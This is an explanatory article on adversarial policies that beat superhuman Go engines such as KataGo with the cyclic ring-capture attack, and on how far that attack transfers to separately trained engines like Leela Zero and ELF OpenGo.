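# Attacks that transfer between independently trained Go engines, and what agreement between engines can prove

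## Go engines and the attack first found against KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players each try to surround more of the board than the other. Programs that play Go and evaluate positions are called engines. In 2016, DeepMind's engine AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and in the years that followed, engines surpassed the best human players. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, became the strongest engine that anyone could download, and both amateurs and professionals use it to study their games.

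In 2022 researchers at MIT, UC Berkeley and the AI safety group FAR AI trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), loses to beginners but wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human strength. It wins by leading KataGo to make a specific mistake in judging ring-shaped groups of stones. The same attack then beat engines that other teams had trained separately. This matters to anyone who trusts a verdict more because several engines agree on it, since the added safety depends on how often the engines make the same mistakes.

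### Stones, liberties and living groups

The players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

Eight black stones can form a square ring, three to a side, with the middle point empty and no other stones nearby. Each stone touches the next, so the eight form one group. The group has thirteen liberties, twelve around the outside and one in the middle. White cannot start in the middle, because a stone there would have no liberties, and most versions of the rules forbid such a move unless it captures something. But if White occupies all twelve outside points, the middle becomes Black's last liberty, and White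 can play there to capture all eight stones.

If the ring encloses two separate empty points, White can still fill the outside but cannot fill both inner points at once. A white stone on either point captures nothing while the other is open, so White can never take the group. Players call the enclosed points eyes, and a group with two of them is alive. A group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a living group or capturing some of the stones around it. Otherwise it is dead, even if it stays on the board for many more moves. When opposing groups without two eyes surround each other, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured first.

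The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the scoring rule in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the paper that introduced KataGo, players score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround, and the player who moves second gets a compensating bonus, typically 7.5 points. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Matches between programs need a mechanical rule instead, and the first attack on KataGo exploited this difference.

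### How an engine chooses a move

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare the two parts of a modern engine to intuition and simulation. The intuition comes from a neural network with two outputs. One, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability of being a good one. The other, the value network, estimates who is likely to win. (They usually share most of their layers, but the two names have stuck.)

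The simulation is a tree search. Starting from the position on the board, the engine follows a line of play through positions it has already considered, adds one new position at the end, gets the network's evaluation of it, and updates the averages along the line. Each such step is a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how far the engine looks ahead. At every fork, KataGo's search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

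V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, P(c) is the policy network's probability for it, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position, and n(c) is the number of visits to this move. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high probability and few visits. When the visits run out, the engine generally plays the move with the most visits.

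Both terms come from the network, so a bad enough network error can persist through a long search. With the constants in Wu's paper, an unvisited move starts with a penalty of up to 0.2 in the value term. A move that the policy network gives a probability of one in a thousand would get its first visit only after roughly 30,000 visits to the position, provided the favourite's evaluation stays steady.

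The network learns from games that the engine plays against itself, a method called AlphaZero-style training after the DeepMind program that made it famous. Training starts from random play and uses no human games. For each recorded position, the policy network learns to predict the distribution of visits at the end of the search, so that it can approximate the search's result without searching. The value network learns to predict the final result of the game. As the network improves, so does the search, which then provides better training targets. Both players are always equally strong, so the opponent gets harder to beat as the engine improves.

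During training, KataGo also mixes 25% random noise into the policy probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search also tries unlikely moves. Wu reports that the first main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers have since extended the training far beyond that. The network still learns only from the positions that occur in its training games.

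### What "superhuman" means here

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. They started with ELF OpenGo, a Facebook engine that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals while using 80,000 visits a move. They inferred that it would win at least 90% of its games against the world's best player, then rated 3845, which would put ELF OpenGo at 4245 or higher. They then used games between engines and the measured effect of extra visits to estimate KataGo's rating from ELF OpenGo's.

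Playing directly from its policy network, without search, the strongest KataGo network of the time was rated at about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With eight visits per move, it was among the top 500 players in the world. It surpassed the best humans at about 128 visits, and at 512 its rating was more than 600 points above that of the top-ranked player.

These figures are rough. Twenty wins out of twenty show, at 95% confidence, only that the win rate against those professionals is above 83%, and the chain assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But the margin at higher visit counts is wide enough to allow for considerable error. A recent human win is also consistent with these figures. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo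 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the handicap put him 18.5 points ahead on the board at the start of the deciding game, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. They let themselves feed any position to the victim's network and look at its output, but not read its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access.

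The adversary was trained with KataGo's own methods, with a few changes. It played the frozen victim instead of itself, and only its own moves went into its training data, because it was meant to exploit the victim, not imitate it. Its tree search also had to account for two different players. At its own turns in the tree, it used a formula like the one above with its own network, and at the victim's turns it drew a move from the victim's policy network. This only approximates the real victim, which searches before it moves, but simulating that search at every such point would have multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits.

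The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller than its opponent's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the team first trained it against an early, weak version and moved to a later one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once it faced the strongest network, they raised the required win rate to 75% and increased KataGo's search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072.

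A first training run, which used a shorter schedule of victims without search, found the pass attack. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Under the mechanical scoring rule, the scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring that territory, although a human would have treated them as dead. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and took very little compute to find. Some Go players objected that it worked only under computer rules. The team then patched the victim so that it could not pass while passing might still hurt it, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. Training against the patched victim produced the cyclic attack.

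That adversary cost 2,223 days of computing on a V100, a standard graphics processor of the period. KataGo's own training had cost at least 15,881, so the attack took about 14% of the victim's compute, or a little less. An earlier version, at 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The finished adversary, always using 600 visits a move itself, had the following record against KataGo with the patch removed:

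| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With only fifty games, the true rate in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

More search helps the victim. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary. Each was the last position from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it ranked a winning move first in eight. However, the adversary had adapted as its opponents searched more. When the finished version played KataGo at ten million visits, its traps closed an average of 8.4 moves after the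 last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in the games against weaker search. In five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

### The cyclic attack, stage by stage

The eight-stone ring described earlier is a small cyclic group. In the attack, the victim's stones form a large ring around some of the adversary's stones. The team's project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary forms an inside group, lets the victim surround it, and then surrounds the victim. Wang and colleagues follow one such game move by move, with the adversary as White and KataGo as Black at 1,600 visits.

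Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, already estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human would also prefer Black's position. At move 20 White starts building the bait, a small group in one quarter of the board that is dead by any normal judgment. Elsewhere White stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black. The team suspects that leaving Black the centre helps White later, because an engine that is already strong in an area often doesn't answer moves there.

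Black's stones surround the bait and form a ring. From move 74, White builds a wall outside the ring, mostly with moves that look harmless individually, and over more than a hundred moves cuts it off from Black's other stones. The ring does not have two eyes, but Black can still save it as late as move 189, with a move simple enough that the team's expert thought someone with a few months' experience might find it. Black plays elsewhere, after which the ring cannot escape and nothing Black does in the remaining 109 moves can make up the loss.

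Throughout, White must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The ring needs space too, and the adversary won only on boards that were 12×12 or larger.

In these games, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often a single move before the ring is captured. Wu suggested that engines of this kind have trouble judging the status of ring-shaped groups, which almost never appear in ordinary games.

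In all ten of the KataGo wins that the expert looked at, KataGo had formed a ring or come within one stone of it. In four, the adversary could have made a capture but didn't, in some cases because its search modelled a victim without look-ahead and so did not favour capturing sooner. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but usually with moves that would also have been natural for finishing a won game. So a win for KataGo is weak evidence that KataGo judged the ring correctly, and the adversary's win rate probably understates how often KataGo misjudges the ring.

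### Who beats whom

The adversary plays badly against people. The team ran it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Kyu ranks count down towards 1 as a player improves. One of the researchers, a self-described Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White.

The result is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, meaning that the better of two strong players reliably beats the worse. KataGo was supposed to be easily strong enough for this to apply.

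The comparison with humans is flawed in one respect: when the adversary played people, its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo, so it planned for replies that people didn't make. The team doubted that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

The researchers used this cycle to test whether they had found an attack. A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would have revealed no particular flaw, but a 17-kyu player like this adversary cannot win that way. For the same reason, general strength at Go cannot explain the few games the adversary later won against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

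## How separately the engines were trained

Those wins matter because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are different engines from KataGo. But the people who built Go engines after 2017 published their code, ran each other's networks and sometimes trained on each other's games. Whether two engines count as independently trained therefore depends on what their builders did separately.

### Four levels of independence

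Engines can share weights, training games, code or design. Weights are the most basic level. If one engine runs another's weights or starts training from them, an attack that beats both has exposed only one error. Networks with separate weights can still train on the same games, in which case they have seen the same positions and learned to imitate the same moves. Engines can also share code for the search, the rules of the game or the routine that turns the board into numbers for the network, and a bug in that code affects every engine built on it. Finally, two teams that never exchange a file can still share a design if they follow the same published paper, which may lead them to use the same type of network and search formula and train their networks to predict the same things.

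A hybrid from 2018 combined ELF OpenGo's weights with Leela Zero's code. Facebook (2018) released ELF OpenGo's code and weights that May, and according to the forum user Uberdude, in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, someone soon converted the weights to run inside Leela Zero's program. The first conversion was faulty and lost badly. An attack that beat both the hybrid and the original ELF OpenGo would show that the difference in search code didn't matter, but it would be no evidence that two networks had learned the same mistake, because both use the same network. Wu used this combination to rate ELF OpenGo against KataGo, so it helps to know which network and which program a test used.

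### Eight engines from one family

| Engine | Builder and date | Recipe | Training games | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | David Wu, later with volunteers; from 2019 | AlphaZero, heavily modified | Its own, some from outside starting positions since 2020 | Code, weights, games |
| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers; from 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Its own, plus games by ELF networks from 2018 | Code, weights |
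| ELF OpenGo | Facebook; 2018, new network in 2019 | AlphaZero | Its own | Code, weights, games |
| Minigo | Go enthusiasts with some Google resources; by 2018 | AlphaGo Zero | Its own | Code |
| SAI | An academic group, CuriosAI; by 2019 | AlphaGo Zero, on Leela Zero's code | Self-play | Code, weights |
| FineArt | Tencent; by 2018 | Same family, details closed | Undisclosed | Nothing |
| Golaxy | A Chinese research group; by 2019 | Same family, details closed | Undisclosed | Nothing |
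| AlphaZero replica | DeepMind; by 2021 | AlphaZero | Undisclosed | Nothing |

All eight engines descend from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero of 2017 or its successor AlphaZero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists even FineArt and Golaxy as proprietary implementations of these methods. The two methods are similar, but AlphaGo Zero adopts a new network only if it wins at least 55% of 400 games against the current one, while AlphaZero skips this test.

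The open engines also started from the same type of network, a convolutional residual network. A convolutional layer updates each point of the board from the points immediately around it, so information about distant stones takes many layers to reach that point. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are nearly identical in design, so one program can run both networks. Leela Zero's documentation describes it as a fairly faithful copy of AlphaGo Zero. One of its few changes is an extra input that lets the network detect the edge of the board equally well with either colour. Otherwise the network receives only the last eight positions and whose turn it is.

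KataGo differs more. Its network also receives some precomputed facts about the board, including which stones have one, two or three liberties. At several depths it computes averages and maxima over the whole board, a technique called global pooling, so that information from one part of the board reaches distant parts in fewer layers. Besides the winner, it learns to predict the final score and the owner of every point. According to KataGo's run history, global pooling and ownership prediction came out of Wu's earlier experiments, which mostly trained networks on professional games. Human play therefore had some influence on KataGo's design.

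Wu also took ideas from the other engines. KataGo follows Leela Zero in how it values unvisited moves and in starting with a small network that is enlarged during training. A small adjustment to the policy probabilities at the start of each search came from SAI. Borrowing ideas doesn't transfer weights or games between engines, but it makes their designs less separate than one would expect from the list of builders.

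The engines used different amounts of search while generating their games. ELF OpenGo used 1,600 search steps a move and Leela Zero used 3,200. In its 2019 run, KataGo used 100 to 200 on most turns and 600 to 1,000 on a random quarter of turns, and it learned its policy only from the larger searches.

The engines' scoring rules differed less. Leela Zero trained under Tromp–Taylor rules, the mechanical rule set common in computer Go, with the second player's bonus fixed at 7.5 points. ELF OpenGo used Chinese rules, which count points the same way. KataGo trained on variations of Tromp–Taylor with different bonuses and board sizes, and added Japanese rules in the run that began in December 2019. SAI made the bonus variable. These differences matter for the pass attack but much less for the cyclic attack, because a player who loses a huge group loses many points under any of these rules.

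### How much Leela Zero learned from ELF OpenGo

When Facebook released ELF OpenGo, its network was far stronger than Leela Zero's. Tian and colleagues report that it beat Leela Zero in 980 games and lost 18, with both engines given 50 seconds a move. The repaired hybrid then beat the best Leela Zero network at the time by 402 games to 29, according to 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns*. The release gave the volunteers training Leela Zero a much stronger player that ran on their own software.

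Wu reports that Leela Zero trained at various points on data from stronger ELF networks, which probably made it improve faster than it would have alone. A post in the online-go forum's *Leela Zero progress thread* describes a strong 40-block network trained on a mixture of ELF and Leela Zero games. The project planned to train its main 20-block series on that network's games too, as it was already doing with ELF's. ELF could therefore also influence Leela Zero indirectly, through networks that had learned from ELF.

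None of these accounts gives the share of ELF games. Uberdude put Leela Zero's total at about 7 million self-play games when ELF OpenGo appeared, so Leela Zero already had a long training history of its own. But engines of this type train mainly on recent games, so a total from May 2018 is little evidence of what shaped the final networks. 361points found that Leela Zero's openings changed that month. An early invasion of the corner, previously among its favourite patterns, dropped to tenth place in one new network and twelfth in the next. The author warned that this could be a coincidence, and Leela Zero's opening preferences had shifted before.

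A network trained on another engine's games learns from that engine's judgments as well as its positions. In ELF's self-play games, the search results and the winner both come from ELF's own play, and a network trained on those games learns to predict them. If ELF misjudges some type of position, the mistake can enter the training data as a correct answer.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have different weights and different code but overlapping training games. If an attack developed on KataGo beats both, that is less than two independent confirmations. How much less depends on what share of Leela Zero's training games came from ELF, which is unknown, and perhaps on which ELF network the testers use. Facebook trained its final network from random weights, separately from the prototype it released in 2018. The first ELF games that Leela Zero learned from must have come from the prototype, but Wu's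 wording doesn't rule out later games from the final network.

### KataGo's outside positions

KataGo's main run did use outside positions, though in a more limited way. The third of the three large private runs listed in its run history, g170, trained for 157 days between December 2019 and June 2020. It used no outside data for the first 117 days, and Wu experimented with some in the last 40. In November 2020 volunteers resumed training from the end of g170 in a public run called kata1, which produced the network that Wang and colleagues attacked. According to a copy of KataGo's project introduction, kata1 continued to use external data.

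KataGo's release note *Experimental Neural Nets* describes the method used in 2020. Between 5% and 10% of the training data involved positions from human games and other outside sources. KataGo either started a self-play game from such a position or received a hint there, which made its search look more closely at a particular move that might be unexpectedly good. It then played against itself as usual. One purpose was to improve its play in the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated corner opening.

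The outside sources therefore supplied positions, and KataGo worked out how to play them with its own search. This is a weaker link than the one between ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, because KataGo never learned to imitate another player's moves or to predict the results of another player's games. The added positions should also have broadened its experience. Wu thought the new networks might have become slightly weaker in ordinary self-play because they had to learn shapes that rarely came up there. However, the note has no breakdown of the "other external data", so some positions may have come from games by Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

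*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that in December 2022, KataGo's main training run began to include hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. According to KataGo's training site, the project began generating games in April 2026 with a network from a contributor and the company ZhiziGo, and accepted the additional data used to train it. From August, it switched self-play to transformers, the type of network used in language models. A transfer test on a 2026 KataGo network would therefore involve a network with a different training history from the one attacked in 2022.

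### SAI, Minigo and the closed engines

CuriosAI describes SAI as a fork, or modified copy, of Leela Zero version 0.17, so the two engines share code. SAI's networks may still have been trained separately, since anyone can run the same training program from random weights. Its well-known 9×9 networks could hardly have come from Leela Zero's weights or games, which are for the 19×19 board. But a 9×9 board is too small for the cyclic attack, so those networks can't be used to test it. We would need to know which games SAI's 19×19 networks learned from before treating them as a separate case.

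Minigo began as an independent attempt to replicate AlphaGo Zero, with some computing resources from Google. It builds on MuGo, Brian Lee's earlier Python program, and not on Leela Zero. Tian and colleagues list it among the projects that use no external data. On this evidence, it shares no weights, games or code with KataGo, though it follows the same basic design.

Outsiders cannot tell how separately FineArt and Golaxy were trained. Wu observed that Golaxy appeared to predict scores, as KataGo does, but knew of no publication describing its methods. The developers of either engine could have trained it on public data without telling anyone. Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) announced the release of all 20 million of ELF OpenGo's self-play games and 1,500 intermediate networks, and KataGo's games are also free to download. A network posted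 on KataGo's site in March 2026 is at least one example of commercial use. A contributor trained it mostly on KataGo's public data, with support from ZhiziGo. This is not evidence that the developers of FineArt or Golaxy did the same. But if a closed engine is vulnerable to the cyclic attack, outsiders cannot tell whether it developed the weakness independently or learned it from another engine's games.

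DeepMind's AlphaZero replica is also closed, although its training method is well known. Wang and colleagues trace the replica to work by Schmid and colleagues in 2021. DeepMind had its own methods and ample computing power, so it had little reason to train on another engine's games. Outsiders can't confirm that it didn't, or run the KataGo adversary against the replica. Another team exploited the replica with an adversary trained directly against it, but that doesn't test transfer.

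### Which pairs give the cleanest test

The KataGo adversary beat two engines it had not trained against, and ELF OpenGo is the better test. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo's final network from random weights on 2,000 graphics processors in about 16 days, and released it in February 2019. Wu's first serious KataGo run took place that month, so ELF OpenGo cannot have learned from KataGo's games. As far as the documents show, KataGo could have learned from ELF OpenGo only through the unspecified outside positions it began using in 2020.

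That gap could be closed, because all the networks from g170 are public, including those from day 117, before any outside data came in. By KataGo's own rough estimate, the best of these was already more than 200 Elo points stronger than a late Leela Zero network. A new adversary could be trained against it and then tested on ELF OpenGo, which has no known link to it in weights, games or code.

KataGo and Leela Zero are the next best pair. They have separate weights and code, but KataGo's search uses several of Leela Zero's ideas. The two projects also overlapped in time, so their dates don't rule out borrowing, whereas the dates for KataGo and ELF OpenGo do. KataGo and Minigo look about as separate on paper as KataGo and ELF OpenGo. A test between Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would be much less informative because they share games. If an attack transferred between Leela Zero and SAI, their shared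 code could be the reason.

Even the most separately trained of these pairs shares the basic design. If KataGo and ELF OpenGo make the same mistake, the cause is not copied weights or a common program, but it might be the AlphaZero method, the convolutional network, or something about Go itself. Researchers later built a transformer engine for a controlled test to distinguish between the last two.

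## The trained adversary against engines it had never met

Wang and colleagues took the finished cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, and played it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. This tested zero-shot transfer, which means using an attack on an engine that had no part in its training. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo.

These win rates are far below the adversary's 97.3% against KataGo, but any wins against superhuman engines are significant because other 17-kyu players don't beat them.

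### The matches

The adversary used 600 visits a move, as it had against KataGo. Leela Zero used its final network, released in February 2021, and up to 40,000 visits a move with no time limit. ELF OpenGo used its final network and 80,000 rollouts a move (a rollout is roughly equivalent to a KataGo visit). The team turned off resignation for both engines, so they had to play lost games to the end.

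| Victim | Search per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 132 | 8 | 6.1% | 3–12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 142 | 5 | 3.5% | 1–8% |
| KataGo | 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% | 96–98% |

The intervals treat every game as an independent trial. If the engines partly repeated earlier games, the real uncertainty is larger. Even if the games were independent, the gap between 6.1% and 3.5% could easily be due to chance, so these matches don't show that Leela Zero is more vulnerable than ELF OpenGo.

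The evidence that the victims played at a superhuman level is more direct for ELF OpenGo than for Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo had won 20 games against professionals with an older, weaker network and the same amount of search. Leela Zero had no comparable record, so the team played both engines against KataGo at 128 visits, where they estimate that KataGo overtakes the best humans. Both engines won most of those games. This is a looser check than a match against professionals, because it again assumes that results against one opponent carry over to another. Still, nothing suggests that either engine was weak in ordinary play.

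### What a score of 3.5% means

Lawrence Chan, who had given the team feedback on drafts of the paper, at first thought the low rates suggested a problem with one particular program, and that the result was weak evidence about Go engines in general. He pointed out in an online discussion that the adversary did not transfer very well to Leela Zero.

Tony Wang, the paper's first author, answered for the team that even 3.5% was far too high for such a weak player. The Elo scale makes this precise. A player rated D points below an opponent should score, on average,

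E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Solving for the rating gap gives D = 400 × log₁₀((1 − E)/E). For a score of E = 3.5%, (1 − E)/E is about 27.6, so D is about 576 points. Given the uncertainty in the win rate, D could be anywhere from roughly 420 to 770 points.

Wang and colleagues estimate that ELF OpenGo's final network, with this amount of search, is rated 4395 or higher. A player 576 points below that would have a rating of at least 3819, close to the 3845 of the world's top-ranked player at the time. Even a gap of 770 points would leave a rating of about 3625, which is still elite. In his reply to Chan, Wang calculated that someone who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked player would be among the top 250 players in the world, but the adversary loses to amateurs.

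The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a real novice would beat ELF OpenGo. They put Lee Sedol 2,068 Elo points above GnuGo, an older Go program that ranks at 10 or 11 kyu on the KGS server. The Elo formula predicts that GnuGo would beat Lee about once in 150,000 games. The adversary ranks six or seven grades below GnuGo, and ELF OpenGo is stronger than Lee, so a real player of the adversary's rank should win even less often. The formula is unreliable across a gap this wide, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 5,000 for the adversary's five wins in 142 games to be unremarkable.

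Another possible explanation is that strong engines sometimes lose to any sufficiently strange play. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo with scripted players that made random moves, stayed near the edge of the board, filled the board in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge player won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but none of the scripts did well once KataGo had at least four visits a move. The team ran these controls only against KataGo, but Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo used thousands of times more search than four visits a move in their games against the adversary.

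Chan withdrew his objection. He accepted that the adversary's win rates were those of a much stronger player, and that nearly all the top engines seemed to share the weakness. By then he had evidence besides the matches, because Wang had told him of a human win over Leela Zero and of test positions that two closed engines misjudged.

I would not call Chan's first reading simply wrong, though.

This program would lose about 27 of every 28 games against ELF OpenGo. But for someone who consults several engines, the fact that they share a flaw matters more than how reliably one program can exploit it.

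### Confirming that it was the same attack

The Elo argument shows that the adversary exploits some weakness in each engine, but not that the weakness is the same one it had found in KataGo. Wang wrote in the same discussion that the adversary won these games with the cyclic attack.

The published scores fit his account. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists two of the wins over Leela Zero, one by 354.5 points with Black and one by 367.5 with White. The board has 361 intersections, and White received 6.5 points for moving second, so these are the largest possible margins for each colour, and Leela Zero owned nothing on the board at the end. These scores rule out the pass attack, which wins while most of the victim's stones are still in place.

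The adversary's two wins lasted 625 and 778 moves, while six losses on the same list took between 226 and 335. With resignation off, Leela Zero apparently kept playing after the decisive capture until it had lost everything else too. The adversary lost those six games by only 21.5 to 52.5 points, but these margins aren't evidence that the games were close, because Leela Zero is trained to win and gets no extra reward for winning by more.

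### Why the win rate fell

Extra search can't explain much of the drop. Leela Zero searched about ten times as much as KataGo did in the 4,096-visit match, and ELF OpenGo about twenty times as much, but even with a million visits a move, KataGo still lost 82% of its games.

A more plausible cause is that the team left KataGo's policy network in the adversary's search for the transfer matches. At every turn the adversary started from the real board position but planned for the replies KataGo would have favoured, though it was playing a different engine. Wang explained that modelling the other engines properly would have taken a lot of extra programming, and he wasn't sure it would have helped.

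Experiments on KataGo show that a poor model of the opponent can lower an adversary's win rate. The adversary behind the pass attack normally modeled KataGo as playing without search, and it won 15% of its games against KataGo with eight visits a move. When it simulated KataGo's search as well, it won 88%.

The cyclic adversary had a milder version of the same problem. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let KataGo escape. Simulating some of KataGo's search corrected the mistake in all five positions, though one needed 100,000 simulated visits. In these games the adversary modelled its opponent with the right network but without the search, whereas against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo the network was wrong too.

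Wu, KataGo's author, offered a broader explanation in the discussion under the name "polytope". He had tried ring positions on several engines by hand and found that they all made the same gross misjudgment. But the engines have different styles, so some may happen to choose moves that make the trap harder to build. He thought the main reason for the gap was that the adversary had trained to beat KataGo and never against the others.

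He attributes this to what the adversary learns during that training. For most of the game its position is objectively lost, and many of the opponent's possible moves would ruin its plan. The adversary can either leave the opponent as few of those moves as possible or leave plenty of them open, provided that KataGo never plays them. Training against KataGo alone rewards the second approach, because the adversary can learn KataGo's habits and rely on them.

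Wu saw the same carelessness once the adversary had a winning position. It often made several mistakes that gave up the win, but won anyway because KataGo didn't exploit them. The adversary therefore never learned that these moves were mistakes. A different engine might exploit one without recognising the danger, just because it preferred a move KataGo didn't, for unrelated reasons.

This is an experienced player's reading of the games, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. But by a rough calculation, even a small chance of accidental interference on each move would usually spoil the trap. In the game described earlier, KataGo made about 57 moves between move 74, when the adversary began its wall, and move 189, when escape became impossible. If another engine had a 5% chance of spoiling the trap on each of those moves, the trap would survive all 57 with probability 0.95⁵⁷,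 or about 5%. A 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to only about a 0.05% chance per move that KataGo spoils the trap.

The 5% is invented, and real moves aren't independent. Still, an engine could misjudge every ring it formed and lose only one game in twenty, and an engine that judged most rings correctly could have the same record. Win rates can't distinguish between these cases, so it matters how engines judge ring positions that someone sets up directly.

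### The same pattern within KataGo's own training

If an attack is tailored to how one network plays, it should also work less well against other versions of the same engine. Wang and colleagues could test this because KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

Researchers trained one adversary against the latest network and another against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each did better against the network it had trained on, regardless of the amount of search. The latest network is much stronger, so if general strength were the deciding factor, both adversaries should have done better against the earlier checkpoint.

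The pass attack became specialised too. Its adversary trained first against the same earlier checkpoint, then against later ones. By the end it won nearly every game against the latest network playing without search, but only about 22% of games against the checkpoint it had started with.

The team found a clue to how this happens in games against a much earlier and smaller network. Partway through training, the cyclic adversary used a forerunner of its final attack, capturing large groups that were short of liberties but usually not ring-shaped. This worked well against later KataGo networks without search and increasingly badly against the early one. The team's Go expert looked through the games and suspected that the early network was no better at recognizing the danger. It seemed to make more defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save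 the group, which is the kind of accidental escape Wu described.

A later experiment gives the most useful comparison with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, Wang and colleagues retrained the cyclic adversary against one of the resulting networks, which had 60 blocks of layers. The adversary won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, but only 12.75% of 400 games against an 18-block KataGo network at the same number of visits. KataGo's public run trains networks of different sizes on the same self-play games, so both had learned from largely the same data. Retraining also cut the adversary's win rate against its original target from 97.3% to 55.8%.

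So the win rate can drop sharply without separate training, or even different training games. The low rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are therefore weaker evidence that those engines really differ in what they misjudge.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that transferred less widely than the error it exploited. An adversary trained against a KataGo network from December 2023 won 91% of its games at 512 visits with a trick that doesn't involve rings. The attack seemed to work only on recent networks, but when Wu examined older ones, he found that they misjudged the same positions. He concluded that the adversary had probably specialised in steering one particular network into those positions.

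However, training against a network doesn't always produce the strongest attack on it. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary against a KataGo network from May 2024 and tested it on the one from December 2023. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of its games, compared with 27% for an adversary trained against the December network itself. This transfer is much easier than one between engines, because the two networks share an architecture and the later one continues the earlier one's training. Still, the result shows that how much an adversary specialises depends on how its training happens to go, and that another adversary trained on KataGo might do better or worse than the first against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

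### The experiment in the other direction

Wu predicted that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would beat its target consistently. No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction or played such an adversary against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues list the adversaries from both papers with their targets, and none was trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. The closest evidence comes from the team's own transformer engine. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against that engine, and a retrained version won 78%.

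Researchers could test Wu's prediction with less compute by retraining the existing adversary against ELF OpenGo. But that adversary can already build rings, so its success would be little evidence of what an adversary trained only against ELF OpenGo would find. To learn that, researchers would have to train a new adversary from random weights. If it discovered the cyclic attack, rings would be an easily found weakness in both engines. If it found a different attack, researchers could try that on KataGo and learn about a second error.

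The choice of starting point matters because the existing matches all test an error that the adversary learned to exploit in KataGo. They show that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero share this error to some degree. They don't show how many of those engines' own worst errors KataGo would share, which someone needs to know before using KataGo to check either engine's verdict.

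## Human players and test positions across engines

People have also learned the attack and played it themselves, and KataGo's developer and others have set up ring positions by hand to see how various engines evaluate them. These games and tests add to the evidence from the adversary's matches about how engines evaluate rings. They cover six engines besides KataGo, but much of the evidence consists of forum posts and one-line reports.

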